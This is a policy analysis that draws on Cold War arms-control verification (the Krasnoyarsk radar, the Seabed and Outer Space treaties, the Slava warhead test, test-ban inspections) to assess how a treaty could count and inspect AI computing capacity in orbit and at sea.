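The United States detected the radar while the Soviet Union was still building it, but construction continued for another four years and three months. Dismantling began almost seven years after detection. The radar never went into operation, partly because such radars took years to build. A similar one at Pechora, started in 1975, did not enter service until 1984.

This slowness was one reason for limiting radars. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a secret memorandum of September 1988, Nitze and Timbie recalled that both sides had recognised in 1972 that large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. A new radar would therefore give years of warning. For the same reason, they thought switching off the Krasnoyarsk radar would not be enough. The Soviet Union would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them,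 so that rebuilding would take as long as the treaty's drafters had expected. It might be allowed to keep the power supply and support buildings.

The Reagan administration was divided over how to respond. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, its legal and policy experts agreed that the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty. But some of them opposed declaring a material breach, which could have justified suspending the treaty, partly because four years had passed since the discovery.

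Krasnoyarsk is encouraging evidence that satellites can find a large fixed structure and that analysts can identify it by comparing it with others of its kind. It gives much less reason to expect a violation to end quickly after detection. The radar was still unfinished when construction stopped, more than six years after it began, so it never operated while the two governments argued about it. A facility built in one year would have been in use for most of the dispute.

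### Observation on the seabed

The Seabed Treaty, which entered into force in May 1972, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor, along with structures specifically designed to launch, store or test them. The ban begins 12 nautical miles from the coast. Within that distance, a coastal state may put such weapons on its own seabed, so the other parties have no right under the treaty to check there.

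Beyond the line, any party may observe another's activities on the seabed as long as it does not interfere with them. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. If that does not resolve the matter, the parties concerned must cooperate on further steps, which can include inspecting the object. When nobody knows who put a structure there, the observer asks other states in the region. A party can also take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

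These steps would help if someone found a suspicious structure, but the treaty has no inspectorate to look for one. A party may use its own instruments or seek help from another state or the UN. Few countries can search the deep seabed. SIPRI's *Verification* reports that many states find relying on other countries' national technical means highly unsatisfactory and would prefer an international system.

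The Seabed Treaty has produced no dispute comparable to Krasnoyarsk, but this is only weak evidence that its verification works. Nuclear states had a better way to keep missiles under water than launchers fixed to the seabed, because they could put them on submarines, which can move.

### Satellites whose purpose is unknown

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit but provides no way to check what a satellite carries. Parties' representatives may visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice, but this right does not cover satellites orbiting the Earth.

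The dispute over Russia's Cosmos 2553 shows how much this omission matters. Russia launched the satellite on 5 February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres high and said it would test equipment under radiation. In 2024 American officials linked it to a Russian project to develop a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. They did not say it carried a nuclear weapon, and Russia denied any plan to put one in space.

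The United States based its public case mainly on the satellite's orbit. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said no other spacecraft used the region. She also said its radiation, though higher than in lower orbits, was too low for the accelerated testing Russia had described. This gives a reason to doubt the Russian explanation but does not establish another purpose. A satellite testing parts for a future weapon would violate the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit only if it carried one.

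Radar measurements by the American company LeoLabs later indicated that the satellite was tumbling, which suggested that it might no longer be working, but they did not reveal its cargo. Silverstein (2023) notes in *Verifying Compliance* that verification can establish what has happened but not a state's intentions.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The resolution would not have created a right to inspect satellites.

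### Detecting a warhead aboard a ship

Naval cruise missiles presented a similar problem. Huisken's monograph on the missiles and SALT II explains that observers cannot reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its exterior, its test flights or what carries it. The same kind of missile could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so counting launch tubes would not give the number of nuclear weapons.

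In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested whether radiation detectors could show that a ship's cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Soviet navy let them examine a cruiser in the Black Sea, the *Slava*, which carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. An American team organised by the Natural Resources Defense Council placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube. Within minutes it recorded gamma rays at energies characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet scientists also detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter a few tens of metres away.

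A rough calculation shows why distance matters. A warhead with 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 400,000 neutrons a second. If nothing absorbs them, the number crossing each square metre at a distance R is

F = 400,000 / (4πR²)

At 50 metres, the warhead's neutron signal is about 13 neutrons a second, which a large detector can pick up against the natural background. At 5 kilometres the signal is 10,000 times weaker, and the air would absorb almost all of it. A satellite could not detect the warhead. Instruments in orbit have detected gamma rays from Soviet reactors, but a working reactor is a far stronger source.

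The experiment therefore showed that inspectors could detect an unshielded warhead with the owner's permission, or perhaps from very close by. It involved one warhead in a known place on one ship, so it did not test searching a fleet or the effect of shielding. The United States and the Soviet Union left nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles out of START's verification system. Alongside the treaty, they made political declarations that neither would deploy more than 880 long-range ones, but they did not agree to inspections to check the number.

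### How much verification is enough

No treaty is fully verifiable, so governments need a standard for how much uncertainty they will accept. In the 1970s, American officials adopted a standard they called adequate verification, which required detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration considered this too lenient. Its standard of effective verification also covered smaller violations that might require a political response. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice when officials defended treaties before the Senate.

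The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) defines adequacy by its effect on a potential violator. The chance of timely discovery has to be high enough to deter a significant violation. In a simple model, a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating does not pay when

p > G / (G + L)

A 20 per cent chance of discovery (p) is enough if the gain (G) is a quarter of the loss (L), but the chance must exceed 80 per cent if the gain is four times the loss. Engineers can estimate p for a given set of sensors, but G and L depend on how a government values a military advantage and how it expects others to react.

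The Mershon paper argues that p was high for new missiles because a secret programme would have to escape detection during development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

This assumes the chances are independent, which is doubtful if the same camouflage or coding hides several stages. A state that secretly made more of an existing missile would skip development and testing, so it would have only two stages to hide and its chance of escaping would rise to 25 per cent. The authors considered 50 per cent a pessimistic figure and thought American sensors did much better.

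### Three inspections or seven

The early 1963 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban show how politics can decide the standard for verification. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections would provide reassurance but also opportunities for espionage.

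Neither number followed from the seismology. As an illustration, suppose that the instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year, that some were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test.

| Secret tests among 70 tremors | Chance of finding at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |

Real inspectors would do better than this calculation suggests, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the calculation cannot show whether either number is enough, because that depends on how much one secret test would matter and how much a government would fear being caught.

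The two sides also argued about how easily a state could hide a test. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says the effect was real but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters could stress how difficult such a test would be to carry out.

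The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where national technical means could monitor them. It left out underground tests because the negotiators did not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The Soviet Union continued underground tests until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

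## Treaty rules that would let compute be counted from outside

No treaty limits computing capacity, so nobody has tested whether the rules that made missiles countable would work for it. They would probably work better in orbit than at sea, because radars can already track every large satellite. The parties would mainly have to agree on how much computing capacity to count for each one.

Baker and colleagues explain that a cap on how much computing power someone owns is simpler to verify than a rule about its use. Observers need the owner's declarations and some assurance that there are no undeclared clusters, but they don't have to learn what the declared chips are doing, so counting rules suit this kind of cap.

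### Counting solar panels

A counting rule for orbit could treat each square metre of solar panel as a fixed amount of computing capacity. Suppose the parties adopt the 250 watts per square metre that Quartz gives for SpaceX's AI1 and allow 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. Then

count = panel area × 250 / 1,000 = panel area / 4

with the area in square metres. A 400 kW satellite, like the one in Jangid and colleagues' simulation, would need 1,600 square metres and count as 400 H100-equivalents. A limit of 100,000 would allow 250 of them.

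Panel area is a better basis for counting than rated power, because nobody can observe a rating from outside and the published figures for AI1 have varied widely. The parties could use the declared rating as a check.

The table applies the rule to different satellites that all generate 400 kW.

| Use of the 400 kW | Panel area | Count under the rule | H100-equivalents on board |
|---|---|---|---|
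| H100s at 1 kW each | 1,600 m² | 400 | 400 |
| H100s at 1.5 kW each | 1,600 m² | 400 | 267 |
| GB300-class chips | 1,600 m² | 400 | 480–600 |
| H100s at 1 kW each, with 31% efficient cells | 950 m² | 237 | 400 |
| Communications, propulsion or power transmission | 1,600 m² | 400 | 0 |

The third row is based on Converge Digest's description of SpaceX's design, which has about one Nvidia GB300-class rack per 120 to 150 kW. A rack has 72 processors, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so it equals roughly 180 H100-equivalents.

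The fourth row shows that buying better solar cells would let an owner cut the count by 41 per cent. The parties could prevent this by assuming that everyone has the best cells, but then 1,600 square metres would count as 675 H100-equivalents, and owners with cheap cells would be counted as having more power than they did.

Communications satellites would cause the largest overcount. A Starlink V2 Mini has about 105 square metres of panels, so it would count as 26 H100-equivalents, above Scher and colleagues' limit of 16. Five thousand of them would count as 131,000 H100-equivalents, even if none carried an AI chip.

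Electric propulsion is easier to check because it changes the orbit. If a spacecraft's thrusters are 60 per cent efficient and their exhaust leaves at 20 kilometres per second, 400 kW produces

thrust = 2 × 0.6 × 400,000 / 20,000 = 24 newtons

This would raise a 10-tonne spacecraft in low orbit by nearly 400 kilometres a day, which radar would detect. But the same panels could power computers once the spacecraft stopped climbing.

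Other panels may send their power to the ground. According to the Lowy Institute, Meta and Overview Energy are investigating solar power from space for data centres, with a demonstration in orbit scheduled for 2028. The rule would count those panels as orbital compute, even though the chips would be on land.

The safest version would therefore count every satellite with more than a certain panel area as compute unless its owner showed otherwise. For a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, that area would be 64 square metres.

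A treaty could also define which satellites form one cluster, which tracking cannot determine. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips in separate machines belong to one cluster if the links between them total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Commercial laser links between satellites can carry 100 gigabits per second, so a whole constellation could count as one cluster, even if its satellites served thousands of unrelated customers.

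### Better chips

A missile silo always holds one missile, but the same panels can power more compute as chips improve. If chips became 1.6 times as efficient each year, panels that counted as 400 H100-equivalents could power about 1,640 after three years. Better software also reduces the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Together, the two trends would make the same panels about 110 times as useful for training after three years.

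Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training methods and chips, partly because efficient chips make a data centre easier to conceal. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given amount of computing out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using verification to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against them. A counting rule that worked for only a few years could still be useful for that purpose.

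In orbit, the launch date provides a partial solution. Chips are hard to replace there, so the treaty could count each satellite as if it held the best chips available in the year of its launch. The parties should use published chip speeds rather than a trend. A GB300 rack provides 1.2 to 1.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt at 16-bit precision, whereas extrapolating from the H100 at 1.6 times a year would have given about 4. No similar rule would work for floating platforms, where technicians can easily replace the chips.

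The numbers in the treaty's counting rules would need updating. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is regulated if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto, so either could keep an outdated counting rule in force.

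### Concealment and interference

Scher and colleagues borrow the ABM Treaty's bans on deliberate concealment and on interference with national technical means. The ban on concealment would need a careful definition, because ordinary engineering can also make a facility harder to observe. SpaceX dims satellites for the sake of astronomers, cable companies bury cables to protect them from anchors, and underwater data centres use the sea for cooling. An exception for existing practices, like the one in the 1972 treaty, could cover all three.

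A better rule would require owners to make up for what these practices hide. For example, SpaceX could report changes in its satellites' reflectivity, and the owner of a seabed data centre could mark it with a buoy carrying a radio beacon. The ban on interference should also cover commercial satellites, since many parties would have no others to rely on.

### Advance notice

Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice before a party moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The Lowy Institute recommends that satellite operators publish the number, orbits and manoeuvrability of their satellites, and the ground stations they depend on. An enemy could use some of this information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were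 despite a similar risk.

US licensing already gives long notice of commercial constellations. The FCC (2026) invited public comments on SpaceX's application until 6 March and approved it in November, before any launch. But government satellites do not go through this process, and other states have no treaty right to such notice. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states report a satellite's orbit and general function to the United Nations, but only after launch. A compute treaty could also require states to report the panel area, power and type of chip, and set a deadline for reporting before launch.

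### Visible differences and displays

The parties could require compute satellites to look different from communications satellites, as SALT II did for bombers. One such difference would be the lack of large antennas, which TechSpot reports for AI1. This would help identify compute satellites, but a satellite with large antennas could still carry AI chips.

A treaty would also have to define when a changed design becomes a new type with its own count. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the authorised satellites a span of 70 to 75 metres, a difference of 7 per cent. If a treaty applied SALT II's 5 per cent threshold for missile length to satellite span, the shortest and longest versions would be separate types.

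Display on request could mean switching the computers off. A satellite's radiators or a floating data centre's outfall would then cool, and an observer could compare the change with the declared load. This would disrupt the operator more than opening a missile garage, because six 12-hour shutdowns would take up 0.8 per cent of the year and could interrupt training runs. The shutdowns would also not prove that the load was computing.

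### Declared positions and cables at sea

At sea, the most useful precedent may be the ABM Treaty's limits on where missile defences could be deployed. If the parties allowed floating and underwater data centres only at listed positions, observers who found one elsewhere would have evidence of a violation without having to measure its capacity. Declared platforms could keep an AIS beacon on even when moored, making them easier to distinguish from unexplained radar contacts.

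A rule requiring parties to announce power-cable laying would be practical because so few ships can do the work. Parties would announce each cable's route, capacity and customer, and the ships would keep their beacons on. Laying a cable unannounced would breach the treaty, whatever the cable was for. The rule would miss cables laid before the treaty and facilities that generate their own power. It could also miss a cluster beside a declared wind farm, because a cable that brings 200 MW ashore can usually carry as much back out to sea.

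### Agreed hydrophones and surveys

Teague and colleagues think hydrophones and small survey vehicles are promising if states agree to host them, but intrusive enough to need an explicit treaty clause. The number of hydrophones needed depends heavily on how far away each can detect a cluster. The table gives the minimum number needed to cover the waters off a 1,000-kilometre coast, out to the 22-kilometre limit of the territorial sea, assuming ideal spacing.

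| Detection range | Hydrophones needed |
|---|---|
| 20 km | About 30 |
| 5 km | About 340 |
| 1 km | About 8,500 |

The detection range for a large cluster could fall anywhere in this span, so the network could be cheap or impractical. Recordings near one of Highlander's modules would narrow the estimate more than further calculations would.

Navies would probably object to foreign hydrophones, which could also pick up submarines. Surveys by vehicles would be easier to negotiate, since the host could accompany them and keep them away from naval bases. Ten vehicles could survey the same coastal strip in about two months, but any area the host closed to them would go unsearched.

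### Many uses and private owners

A data centre can train AI, forecast the weather or run a bank's website, whereas a missile silo has only one use. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI needs and describe advanced chips as relatively specialised, but electricity as only somewhat so. Rules that count solar panels or power cables rely on electricity, despite its being less specific to AI, because observers can see the equipment that supplies it.

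A violation can also be over quickly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which their draft bans a training run, in less than three hours, and 10,000 would need a little over a day. Displays and inspections would often come too late to catch the run, so the treaty has to prevent large undeclared clusters from existing.

Unlike the missiles limited by past treaties, which governments owned, most of the world's AI chips belong to companies, so a government would have to impose the treaty's duties on those companies through laws and licences. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) describes how the United States divides oversight of satellites among several agencies. The FCC manages spectrum and licensing, the Federal Aviation Administration monitors launches, and a third agency handles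 the link to federal satellite systems. A treaty inspection might have to involve all three. At sea, an owner might avoid the treaty by registering a platform in a country that had not joined.

### States without their own sensors

The United States and the Soviet Union could each check the other, but most members of an AI treaty would lack the satellites and radars to check anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that these states could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each would have an interest in doing so. This works less well for violations by an ally of either, or for violations that both prefer to ignore.

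Scher and colleagues' draft would reinforce the inequality. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China all its information, but doesn't require it to share as much with other members. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own facilities. An AI treaty could instead adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it.

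Weaker states can buy satellite images and tracking data, though the American government can restrict what the companies it licenses collect. No company sells surveys of another state's territorial seabed. A shared agency could help with satellite monitoring. France proposed one at the United Nations in 1978, and an expert study found it technically feasible, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it and it was never created. The European Union has a centre that analyses satellite images for its members.

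### How much to rely on satellites

Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for international verification of clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000. They rely on other methods for smaller clusters. Under their draft treaty, clusters above 10,000 would be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest regulated clusters could take two years.

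Baker and colleagues give satellites only a supplementary role. Three of their six layers use technology in the data centre: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar quantities. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Both proposals would still use satellites to choose sites for inspection, but inspecting a facility at sea or in orbit is harder than selecting it.

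Scher and colleagues assume in their inspection rules that every facility is in some country. The host state must give inspectors access within 24 hours, and they suggest that every cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Inspectors could fly to many platforms by helicopter, but they couldn't enter a sealed module on the seabed until a crane had lifted it, and they couldn't reach a satellite at all. The draft would need a separate clause for orbit or a ban on AI clusters there.

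### Inspection before launch

National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) argues that auditing depends on being able to reach the hardware and watch it operate, and that neither is practical in orbit. It recommends registration and certification before launch, and remote attestation, in which a computer sends cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

The argument is strong for how the chips are used but weaker for how many there are. Inspectors could count the chips in a finished satellite, record their type and seal the compartment. Every satellite of that design would then count as a known number of H100-equivalents. Communications satellites that passed inspection could be exempt from the panel rule. Tokos notes that even Starlink's main rivals depend on SpaceX's rockets, so inspectors at a few launch sites could examine a large share of commercial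 satellites.

Inspectors would not have to open every satellite. Suppose that an owner hid 100,000 H100-equivalents among 10,000 communications satellites, with 100 in each altered one. The owner would have to alter 1,000 satellites, or a tenth of the total. If inspectors opened 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

For a hidden cluster of 10,000, the same sample would have only a 26 per cent chance of success, and inspectors would need to open about 300 satellites to reach 95 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise AI chips when they see them, which could be difficult if the owner presented them as signal processors.

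Checking use after launch is much harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centres, treats physical guarding and inspection as a prerequisite, because seals alone are unlikely to stop a capable state from tampering. Nobody can guard a satellite this way, but its owner can't easily open it either, and radars could detect an approaching servicing spacecraft. Seals should therefore be safer in orbit than on land. The owner could still change the software by radio, and Baker and colleagues expect attackers could defeat the security features in current chips. Any monitoring device would have to be installed before launch, since inspectors could not add or repair one later.

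### Inspection before towing out

At sea, inspection before deployment would be more useful for limiting power than for counting chips. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities for hidden rooms or pipes during construction. Inspectors could check a barge in dock the same way and record its generators, cable connections and cooling pumps. These limit how much computing the barge can support, and replacing them would take visible work.

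The chips are much easier to replace. About 560 racks would hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 180 per rack, and ordinary supply ships could deliver them after the inspectors had left. But the operator of a sealed seabed module has to lift it to change the chips. The treaty could require a new inspection each time, and satellites could watch for unannounced visits by crane vessels.

An owner might also never present a facility for inspection. This would be hard to hide for an orbital facility, because other states would detect the launch and could check it against the list of inspected payloads. A module that left a shipyard uninspected would produce no such signal, so observers would have to notice it in the yard, on its way to the site or as a crane lowered it.
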